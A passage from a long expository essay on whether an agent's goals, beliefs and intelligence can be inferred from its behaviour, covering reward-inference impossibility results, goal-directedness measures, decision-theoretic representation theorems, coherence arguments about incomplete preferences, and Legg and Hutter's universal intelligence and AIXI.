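We can also take the correct planner and reward function, reverse the sign of the reward, and add an instruction to the planner to reverse it back. The behaviour is the same and the complexity hardly changes. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who pursues a goal fairly well from someone who wants the exact opposite and gets everything backwards.

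Armstrong and Mindermann give a less contrived example from poker. Alice has a full house and will lose only if Bob has four tens. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging by his betting. These goals are opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call. We could tell which goal she has by inspecting the procedure in her head, if we knew what its parts referred to.

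Whatever an assistant does to serve such a person, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human is clearly more complicated than the absurd ones. They point out that a sensible explanation has to specify each bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments of what is rational also differ between cultures, and thousands of years of work have produced no simple method for making them.

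This part is weaker. The sensible explanation is complicated, but it might still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, which is complicated too. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics, although a similar argument applies there. "Nothing exists at first, and then these events happen" is an absurd law that fits all of history, and physicists are still searching for a better one. The sign reversal is harder to dismiss, because it works even if the sensible explanation is the simplest one available.

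In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argues that behaviour alone can justify attributing a utility function, which Armstrong and Mindermann deny. Their proofs do not refute her measure, mainly because she does not allow arbitrary planners. Her definition measures how well a policy performs according to a utility function, so it excludes an agent that pursues a goal by minimising it. The first absurd pair corresponds to the constant utility function and the second to the wrapped one, and both score about zero.

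The difference depends on which computation is counted. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that include running time, but these count the time taken to run the planner on the reward function, and the absurd pairs still rank among the simplest. Kosoy counts the computation needed to evaluate the utility function but not the computation needed to maximise it, so an agent that has done the maximising shows a gap.

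Kosoy's restriction to maximisers is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about rationality or preferences that can't be derived from observation. They accept that such assumptions could solve the problem, but it is less clear whether this one is enough for people. Suppose a shopper pays more for chocolate after seeing an irrelevant large number. We can call this a bias, or we can add a preference for paying more after seeing large numbers. The added preference takes more bits to describe, but it also makes the policy harder to match, so the definition doesn't guarantee that the bias description scores higher.

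An observer who already knows the goal is better off. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that do nearly as well as possible across many changes to their environment. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor decides which one works. If we vary the probability of this factor, the agent will switch treatments where it expects them to do equally well, and the switching point reveals something about its estimates of their effects. By repeating this for other changes, an observer who knows the utility function can recover an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect utility.

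### Agent or device?

Another approach is to compare two kinds of explanation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calls a system a device if we describe it by its responses to inputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal it pursues. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case. A neural network that plays Go well is better described as an agent, even if it never looks ahead, because its goal is far easier to state than its many numerical weights.

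The test starts with even odds. It averages the probability that all the candidate devices give to the observed behaviour, does the same for the candidate agents, and compares the two:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}} + M_{\text{device}}}.$$

Agents may make mistakes, so the average covers every rate of error.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared two kinds of explanation for its path. The triangle could be a device that reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, or an agent whose goal is to reach one particular balloon. The scores below are minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability under each kind of explanation, so lower is better.

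| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

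The straight path to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because reaching that balloon at any speed is difficult. The triangle that changes its target counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals occasionally. With a single fixed goal, its agent score is 92.1 and the device explanation scores better.

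A twitching robot would almost certainly count as a device here, since "twitch" is such a simple response. But the result depends on the list of candidate goals. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to describe the triangle that turns at walls as wanting to avoid them, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals.

With unrestricted lists and a plain simplicity prior, the test has the same problem Kosoy encountered. A device can contain a general planning program and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that program to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes devices for computing time. This could make everything look like an agent, because agents are not penalized for the time they spend planning, so they propose doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. Someone still has to decide how much planning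 to allow agents without penalty.

### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, sees cheese on the left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time and away from it otherwise.

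The method considers every level of success that the mouse could achieve and, for each level, finds the most random policy that achieves it. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. The policy that best predicts this mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50,$$

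compared with $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$ for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's "maximum entropy goal-directedness" towards cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

If we do not know a system's goal, we can take its highest score over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues exclude trivial ones by restricting what utility may depend on, for example the position of the mouse but not its actions. They acknowledge that this choice matters a great deal. If utility can be any function of a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

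In one test of the measure, an agent in a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns tries to reach a corner without being blown over a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as its actions became more random. In another test, the target was enlarged from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the best policy heads for the nearest target squares and so looks like a determined attempt to reach those particular squares.

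The measure doesn't account for whether a simple habit would predict the behaviour equally well, so it can misjudge the twitching robot. Suppose that twitching drains the battery faster than anything else the robot can do. "Wants an empty battery" then predicts every twitch while there is charge left, and the robot gets the maximum score. It also gets the maximum score for wanting a full battery, because the measure rates a system that reliably does the worst thing as equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving negative scores to systems that do worse than chance, which would fix the second result but not the first. Kosoy's measure and the device test both avoid the problem because they account for how simple the description "always twitch" is.

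### Newer measures and doubts

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind is objective. In one example, a mouse wanders through a maze that has no cheese. All routes are equally good for getting cheese, so the mouse behaves optimally. MacDermott and colleagues give such a mouse a score of 0, and Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that maze. This objection doesn't seem very damaging, since we can learn little about whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it in a maze that has none.

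Their objection about how specific a goal should be is more serious. A mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. The result with the enlarged target shows that this ambiguity can arise even in a tiny grid, where a narrower goal than the true one explained the behaviour better. Penalising description length would discourage needless detail, but it would also favour a crude goal over a slightly longer true one when both lead to the same actions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system. Kosoy's $g$ avoids part of this criticism because it takes the best case over all priors and utility functions rather than relying on an observer's short list, but this is also why it may fail to single out one goal.

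Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that is meant to separate willingness from ability. The researchers estimate what a system can do in controlled tasks, work out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and compare it with what the system actually does. An agent that could stack blocks but doesn't try would score lower than one that tries its best and drops them. In language models, this kind of goal-directedness differed measurably from performance and carried over between tasks.

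Goals are still hard to infer from behaviour when an agent has false beliefs. A mouse that is wrong about where the cheese is may want it as much as any other mouse, but it will run to the wrong end of the corridor and get a lower score for that goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore compares an agent's actions with the agent's beliefs as well as with the facts. It also cites a 2025 proof that differences between an agent's model of the world and the world itself strictly limit what an observer can learn about the agent's goals from its behaviour.

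## Do the axioms of rational choice fix the probabilities and utilities?

The axioms of rational choice require an agent's choices to be consistent with each other, but they let it want almost anything. Decision theory has theorems that derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, but they don't fully separate its beliefs from its desires. An observer can still explain the same preferences with different probabilities by changing the utilities to compensate.

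### What the theorems assume and deliver

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. They assume four axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
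- **Independence:** an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers X when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery Z.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries in the same order as the agent does. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

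We can measure a driver's utilities by offering gambles. We assign a utility of 1 to a 10-minute trip and 0 to a 40-minute trip, then ask what chance of getting the short trip instead of the long one would be as good as a guaranteed 20-minute trip. A driver who cares about average travel time answers 2/3, so 20 minutes has a utility of 2/3. A driver who enjoys sitting in traffic also satisfies the axioms, but with a utility function that rises with the length of the trip.

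What the axioms forbid is a pattern of choices. In a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between \$1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of \$1 million and a 10% chance of \$5 million. Many take the certain million first and the chance of \$5 million second. With amounts in millions, the first choice requires

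$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and the second requires the reverse. No utility function of money fits both. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people consistently broke Independence in this way.

In a lottery the probabilities are given, but a driver approaching a bridge that may be closed has to judge them. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem therefore starts with preferences between acts, where an act gives a consequence for each possible state of the world. If these preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they rank acts by expected utility, using a utility function and a unique probability function. The probabilities can be inferred from preferences between bets. For example, a driver who would rather win a prize if the bridge is open than the same prize if it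 is closed thinks the bridge is more likely to be open.

### Trading probability against utility

Suppose a driver wants a short trip and believes the bridge is open with probability 0.8. Taking the bridge has an expected utility of −16, and taking the road has −20. We can change the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5 without changing either expected utility if we multiply every utility by 1.6 when the bridge is open and by 0.4 when it is closed.

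| | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original probabilities** | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Take the bridge | −10 | −40 | −16 |
| Take the road | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| **New probabilities** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Take the bridge | −16 | −16 | −16 |
| Take the road | −32 | −8 | −20 |

The same trick works for every act and for any new probabilities $q$ that are positive wherever the old ones, $p$, are. If $u(x)$ is the old utility of consequence $x$, its new utility in state $s$ is

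$$v(x,s) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x),$$

so that $q(s)\,v(x,s) = p(s)\,u(x)$ and every expected utility stays the same. The driver in the lower half of the table thinks the bridge is as likely to be closed as open, but minds a 20-minute trip four times as much when the bridge is open. Perhaps this driver cannot bear to miss an open bridge.

We cannot tell the two drivers apart by watching what they choose after receiving new evidence. Suppose the bulletin that is correct nine times in ten reports that the bridge is open. The original driver then puts the probability that it is open at about 97%, and the two routes have expected utilities of −10.8 and −20. The other driver puts it at 90%, with expected utilities of −16 and −29.6. Both of these utilities are 1.48 times the original driver's, so the two drivers still agree on every choice.

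Economists call a utility function such as $v$ state-dependent, because the value of a consequence depends on the state in which it occurs. This is often reasonable, since an umbrella is worth more in the rain. But the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that it makes beliefs hard to measure. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and someone is indifferent between winning \$1 in the first case and winning \$1 in the second. If a dollar has the same utility in both cases, this person considers them equally likely. If a yen has the same utility in both cases instead, the first case must have probability 0.6, because the first bet pays 100 yen and the second pays 150. The person's belief about the exchange rate appears to depend on which currency we use to measure it.

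Savage's axioms exclude some kinds of state-dependence. They require an agent to rank consequences in the same order in every state, and to keep the same preference between two bets when the size of the prize changes. Our driver meets both requirements. But an agent can rank trips in the same order in every state and still care more about all of them in one state than in another. Savage gets a single probability function only by stipulating that utility does not depend on the state, and no choice the driver makes could confirm this.

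Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, show that dropping the axiom about comparing bets leaves a state-dependent version of expected utility. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, also let utility depend on events and find that the probabilities are then not unique. They give an economic reason for treating one set of probabilities as the agent's own, and that reason has to come from outside the preferences.

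A judge who states both a prior and a utility function in advance can ignore this ambiguity, because the best policy depends only on the product of the two. The ambiguity matters when the judge wants to assess beliefs alone, for example to say that a driver chose sensibly but was too pessimistic about the bridge.

### Wald's theorem

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald found another way to derive priors. For his complete class theorem, he compared decision rules, which are policies for a single decision, by how well each does in each state. A rule is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

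For the driver with the radio, the rules are the same four policies as before. This table gives each policy's average times and the values of $p$, the prior probability that the bridge is open, for which that policy is best.

| Rule | Minutes if open | Minutes if closed | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the road | 20 | 20 | $p$ is below 2/11 |
| Follow the bulletin | 11 | 22 | $p$ is between 2/11 and 18/19 |
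| Always take the bridge | 10 | 40 | $p$ is above 18/19 |
| Do the opposite of the bulletin | 19 | 38 | never |

Doing the opposite of the bulletin is dominated, since following it is faster in both states. Each of the other rules is best for some prior.

Wald proved that when there are finitely many states, every undominated rule is best for some prior. In the bridge example, we can plot each rule as a point, with its time if the bridge is open on one axis and its time if the bridge is closed on the other. Choosing between rules at random fills in the shape between the points. The undominated rules lie on the shape's lower left edge, and at any point on that edge we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the odds of a prior for which that rule is best. With infinitely many states, some undominated rules are not best for any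 prior and are only limits of rules that are. One example is estimating the centre of a bell curve by the sample average, which is the limit of the best rules for wider and wider priors.

The theorem gives a good reason to act as though one had a prior, but it gives no reason to prefer one point on the edge to another. Always taking the road and always taking the bridge are both acceptable under the theorem. A change in utilities can also still be offset by a change in probabilities. If we count each minute as two when the bridge is closed, the dominated rule is still dominated, but the prior at which the driver should start listening to the bulletin moves from 2/11 to 4/13.

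### Do the numbers describe anything in the agent?

Even if we accept Savage's stipulation, the probabilities and utilities may be only a convenient summary of the agent's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg observe that we can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, though there is no teller inside. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. He wants Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would endanger her, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, because preferences are its only input.

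Meacham and Weisberg argue that the claim that no mind could work like that is an additional claim about psychology, and a doubtful one. Many people would drive across town to save \$10 on \$50 of groceries, but not to save \$10 on a \$2,295 computer. Many leave the room to avoid a cockroach they know to be harmless. One could instead define beliefs and desires as whatever the theorem produces. But then nobody who has beliefs and desires could fail to maximise expected utility, and most real people would have neither, because their preferences break the axioms.

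The same gap affects the argument that we *ought* to maximise expected utility. Suppose drinking a glass of whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but Jones pours it down the sink. If Jones's choices fit some puritan's utility function, they satisfy every axiom even though they fail by Jones's own standards. Richard Bradley's *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* makes a related complaint, that decision theorists have seldom separated measuring beliefs and desires from justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like.

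Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), showed that the measured beliefs need not even be probabilities. Replace each probability $p$ with $9p + 1$, so that impossible events get 1 and certain ones get 10. An open bridge then gets 8.2 and a closed one 2.8. These numbers break the laws of probability, but if we also subtract each utility once after multiplying, the bridge scores

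$$(8.2 \times -10 + 10) + (2.8 \times -40 + 40) = -144,$$

and the road scores −180. Both are nine times the original expected utilities, so the preferences do not change.

Zynda suggests treating as real only what all such representations have in common. Many philosophers think this leaves only an ordering of events by how likely they are. Meacham and Weisberg think that is too little. It takes no thought to decide whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Deciding whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being an alien takes longer, presumably because the two probabilities are so close, and an ordering can't show how close they are.

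Edward Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends the view that probabilities describe something real that helps to cause preferences. Elliott compares measuring belief to measuring length. We normally add the lengths of two rods laid end to end, but we could write a length of $m$ metres as $10^m$ and multiply instead. This would change how we write the laws of physics without changing the rods. In the same way, writing each probability $p$ as $9p + 1$ changes the notation but not the beliefs it describes.

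Elliott also proposes a test for when two representations describe the same psychology. It must be possible to convert the beliefs and the utilities separately, value by value, and obtain the same preferences. Zynda's numbers pass this test, but the rescaled driver fails it, because a 20-minute trip that had a single utility of −20 now has −32 in one state and −8 in the other, and no conversion of −20 can give both. By this test, the driver at 0.8 and the driver at 0.5 have different psychologies, although they always make the same choices.

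This seems a good answer to Zynda, but it doesn't help someone who sees only choices. A constructivist, who regards probabilities and utilities as ways of describing preferences, will deny that there are two drivers to tell apart. Patrick Maher calls attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". This view suits a definition of intelligence based on what an agent does, but it gives up the idea that Jones made a mistake.

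### Must a capable agent obey the axioms?

In AI, the usual argument for obeying the axioms is the coherence argument that an agent that breaks them can make a series of trades that leaves it with a loss. Writers on AI safety have often cited theorems as showing that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's mentions losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose probabilities break certain rules will accept bets that are sure to lose money overall, but they constrain only beliefs. Wald's theorem concerns dominated rules, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

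Thornley mainly disputes completeness. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make you prefer it. If it doesn't, you have a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. Gaps seem to make you exploitable, because you might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, without going against any preference. Thornley answers that you can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. After giving up the egg, you would keep the album. This rule doesn't require you to act against your preferences, because you have no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar.

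Some critics think the dispute is about wording, since every theorem has assumptions and completeness can be one of them. Thornley can accept this, because an argument that assumes completeness gives no reason to expect it. Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends each axiom with arguments of this kind, has a more substantial objection. He argues that once you hold the album, the original egg is no longer available, so it gives you no reason to refuse the cheaper one. Thornley replies that this objection concerns what is rational, while the question for AI is what capable agents will do, and an agent with a memory could follow the rule.

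Another reply is that an agent with incomplete preferences can lose out when chance decides which trades it is offered. John Wentworth had once held that an agent unwilling to trade mushroom pizza for anchovy, or anchovy for mushroom, need not be making a mistake. Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents* retracts this and argues that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy. For example, an agent might care about speed and comfort, have no rate of exchange between them, and refuse any trade that makes either worse. A coin toss decides whether it is offered 3 units of speed for 1 of comfort, or 3 of comfort for 1 of speed. It would refuse either offer and gain nothing, whereas agreeing in advance to accept either would gain it an average of 1 unit of each. But accepting both trades is a step towards having a rate of exchange, and so towards complete preferences.

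Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) offers theorems to the contrary, according to which agents can keep their preferential gaps without playing dominated strategies. This matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use such gaps to design an agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. If the gaps close as the agent gains experience, a process called trammelling, the design may fail. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal merely moves all the trammelling to the first moment.

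Thornley seems to be right about the theorems, which leaves open how strong the pressure towards completeness is in practice. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent would reform itself only if it detected the inconsistency, stood to lose enough to care, wanted to avoid the loss, and could change its own preferences. Closing every gap in its preferences also takes thought, and the effort may outweigh the losses from occasional bad trades. On the other side, Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives a reason to avoid gaps. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, Independence conflicts with the plausible principle that anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

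Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that such preferences are very common in everyday life, and that orthodox decision theory gives no advice to people who have them. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that when preferences are incomplete, they correspond to a set of state-dependent expected utilities instead of a single utility function. Such an agent may have no best action, only several actions that no other action beats.

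### Priors as degrees of caring

If choices depend only on the product of probability and utility, the two may be less separate than they look. In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, listed several things that probabilities might be. On one reading, all possible worlds are real, and an agent's probability for a world is how much the agent cares about what happens there. The driver who gives a probability of 0.8 to the bridge being open would then care four times as much about the world where it is open as about the world where it is closed, and the formula for the optimal policy would stay the same.

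The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski has developed a related idea in the framework of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. Their theory does without separate states, acts and consequences. An agent has preferences between propositions, and the value of a proposition is the average utility of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities. In this theory we can trade probability against utility without any state-dependence. Set the zero of utility so that the average over all worlds is 0, and choose a number $c$. Then

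$$P'(w) = P(w)\,\bigl(1 + c\,u(w)\bigr), \qquad u'(w) = \frac{u(w)}{1 + c\,u(w)}$$

gives the same preferences between propositions, as long as every factor $1 + c\,u(w)$ is positive. Here is an example with three worlds and $c = 0.5$.

| World | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middling | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

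The original agent thinks good and bad equally likely. The new one thinks the good world three times as likely as the bad one, but also dreads the bad world much more. They agree about everything. For example, both are indifferent between learning that the world is middling and learning that it is either good or bad. Demski pictures each proposition as an arrow with two coordinates, its probability and its probability times its value. Preferences depend on which arrow points more steeply upwards, so we can tilt the whole picture without changing their order, and what counted as value before the tilt counts partly as probability afterwards. (If utilities have no limit in either direction, the trade is impossible, because some factor would be negative for any $c$ other than 0.)

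For an ordinary bridge, the caring reading seems strained. A driver who expects the bridge to be open is surprised to find it closed, and can compare that expectation with a record of past mornings. Meacham and Weisberg stress that belief is connected to perception, memory and emotion as well as to preference. Because of these connections, we can call 0.8 a belief, and a poor one if the bridge is open only one day in five. A prior over whole worlds, held before any observation, has no track record, and nothing has yet happened that could surprise the agent who holds it. It only weights utilities in the sum, and it is hard to see why such a weight would be a belief about the worlds rather than a measure of how much each one matters.

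## Can one formula score agents across all environments?

If an agent's choices don't determine its prior, anyone who wants to score the agent has to supply one, along with a utility function. Legg and Hutter supplied both in a single formula for a score called universal intelligence. The formula weights every computable environment by the simplicity prior and measures success only by reward.

### From informal definitions to a formula

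Legg and Hutter started from ten existing definitions of human intelligence. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of "adapting oneself to circumstances". W. F. Dearborn wrote of the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and Robert Sternberg of skill in achieving whatever one wants in life. In all of these, an individual deals with something outside itself. The individual can succeed or fail, so it has a goal. It also doesn't know in advance what it will face, because otherwise learning would not matter. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

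Other definitions list particular abilities. One, from a statement signed by 52 experts, includes reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's abilities, whatever they are, because a machine might succeed with abilities that people lack. They also object to Lewis Terman's definition, the ability to think abstractly, because abstract thinking would itself need a definition.

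A test of this ability needs a way to tell the agent its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one, and explaining it in words doesn't work well even with a dog. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards, as animal trainers do. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, guessing one head wins half the time, and each other guess wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. Nobody has to explain the aim of the game because the rewards define it, so each environment specifies a task as well as a world.

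Legg and Hutter also had to decide how much later rewards should count. With a constant discount factor of 0.95 per step, an agent would hardly plan beyond about 20 steps, so choosing the factor would mean choosing how far ahead an intelligent agent looks. Legg and Hutter avoided this choice by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment's schedule of rewards then determines how much the distant future matters.

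Write $V^\pi_\mu$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1. The universal intelligence of $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The set $E$ contains every computable environment that meets the limit on total reward, and it represents the "wide range" in the informal definition. A computable environment can involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the environment's description length, comes from the simplicity prior.

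This weight depends on how complex an environment is, not how difficult it is. An environment that produces very intricate observations but gives the full reward whatever the agent does is easy, yet it gets little weight because it is complex. Legg and Hutter chose complexity so that agents that prefer simple explanations would do well on average.

Here is a toy case with three environments and two agents, P and Q.

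| Environment | Description length | Weight | P's expected reward | Q's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted score** | | | **0.525** | **0.4875** |

P ranks higher, although Q does much better in two of the three environments and has a higher unweighted average (0.70 to 0.43). But environments missing from the table could overturn P's lead of 0.0375. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1 on the kind of reference machine that Legg and Hutter use, so the missing ones could have a total weight of up to 0.125.

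### How some simple agents rank

Legg and Hutter compare the formula's scores with common sense. An agent that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, since it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all others. A basic learner scores higher by keeping a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation, and usually taking the action with the highest average. But it fails in an environment that rewards an action only when it differs from the previous one, because the table leaves out the agent's last action. A learner whose table covers the last two steps can handle this environment.

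Even the improved learner does badly in an environment modeled on a playground slide. At step $k$, resting at the bottom gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, climbing gives none, and sliding from the top gives $2^{-k}$. Over two steps, resting twice yields about $0.09 \times 2^{-k}$, while climbing and then sliding yields $0.5 \times 2^{-k}$. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, although it would climb if it considered the next two.

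These rankings are sensible, but Legg and Hutter base them on arguments about what happens in most environments rather than on calculated scores. They admit that more sophisticated agents are hard to compare this way, and they don't know how well a human would do. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute every environment's description length.

### In what sense is AIXI the most intelligent agent?

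AIXI is the policy with the highest possible score:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \Upsilon(\pi).$$

This is the general formula for an optimal policy, with the simplicity prior as $w$ and total reward as $u$. As Hutter explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI learns by discarding programs that contradict its history. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the remaining programs.

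AIXI gets the highest score by construction. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that a policy has the highest score exactly when it is optimal for the prior used in the score, and remarks that this is "not surprising" given how Legg and Hutter defined the score. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) likewise describes AIXI as optimal for its prior by definition. Hutter had already devised AIXI and a way of ordering agents that matched its equations when Legg and Hutter derived their score, universal intelligence, from that ordering.

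AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent only relative to the simplicity prior on a stated reference machine, and other agents can beat it in particular environments. Suppose only two environments matter and the agent has to choose once, before it has learned anything. In a one-bit environment, going left earns 0.9 and going right earns nothing. In a two-bit environment, the rewards are reversed. Weighted by the prior, going left adds 0.45 to the score and going right adds 0.225, so AIXI goes left. If the two-bit environment is the real one, AIXI earns nothing, while an agent that always goes right earns 0.9.

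The result also depends on which environment has the shorter description, and therefore on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call AIXI "a relative theory" for this reason. Hutter has also made a claim that, unlike the definition, could be false: that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and "likely better so than any other unbiased agent".

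### One goal for every agent

The formula covers an enormous variety of tasks, but success in each of them means getting reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the agent's goal is fixed "in a sense", and compare the agent to a dog that always wants treats but may have to learn a new trick to get them. The comparison doesn't fit an agent that wants something other than reward, such as a robot that is superb at collecting stamps and cares about nothing else. The robot will earn a high reward in environments that happen to reward stamp collecting, but elsewhere its rewards will depend on luck.

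In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allow negative rewards and give each environment a mirror image in which every reward has the opposite sign. An agent that ignores rewards behaves identically in both, so if it earns 0.6 in one, it earns −0.6 in the other. If each environment has the same description length as its mirror image, these rewards cancel and the agent's total score is exactly 0, whether it is the brilliant stamp collector or a robot that only twitches. Not every reference machine meets this condition, but Alexander and Hutter show how to modify one so that it does, by starting every program with a bit that gives the sign of the rewards.

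An agent that seeks punishment as cleverly as another seeks reward gets the negative of the other's score. Alexander and Hutter consider ignoring the minus sign, because someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test must know the right answers and may have meant to fail. They regard both versions as valid, with the signed score measuring performance and the unsigned score measuring the ability to push rewards to an extreme in either direction. Dropping the sign raises the punishment seeker's score, but the stamp collector still scores 0.

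Legg and Hutter have a reasonable defence. They write that an agent might be intelligent without pursuing any objective, but its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Fixing the goal in advance also keeps the definition from being circular. But the stamp collector does pursue an objective, and we could observe how well it does so. Legg and Hutter mention a related problem in animal testing, where it is hard to separate solving a task from finding out what the task is. A low score may mean that an agent can't work out how to get the reward or doesn't want it.

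### Can reward express every goal?

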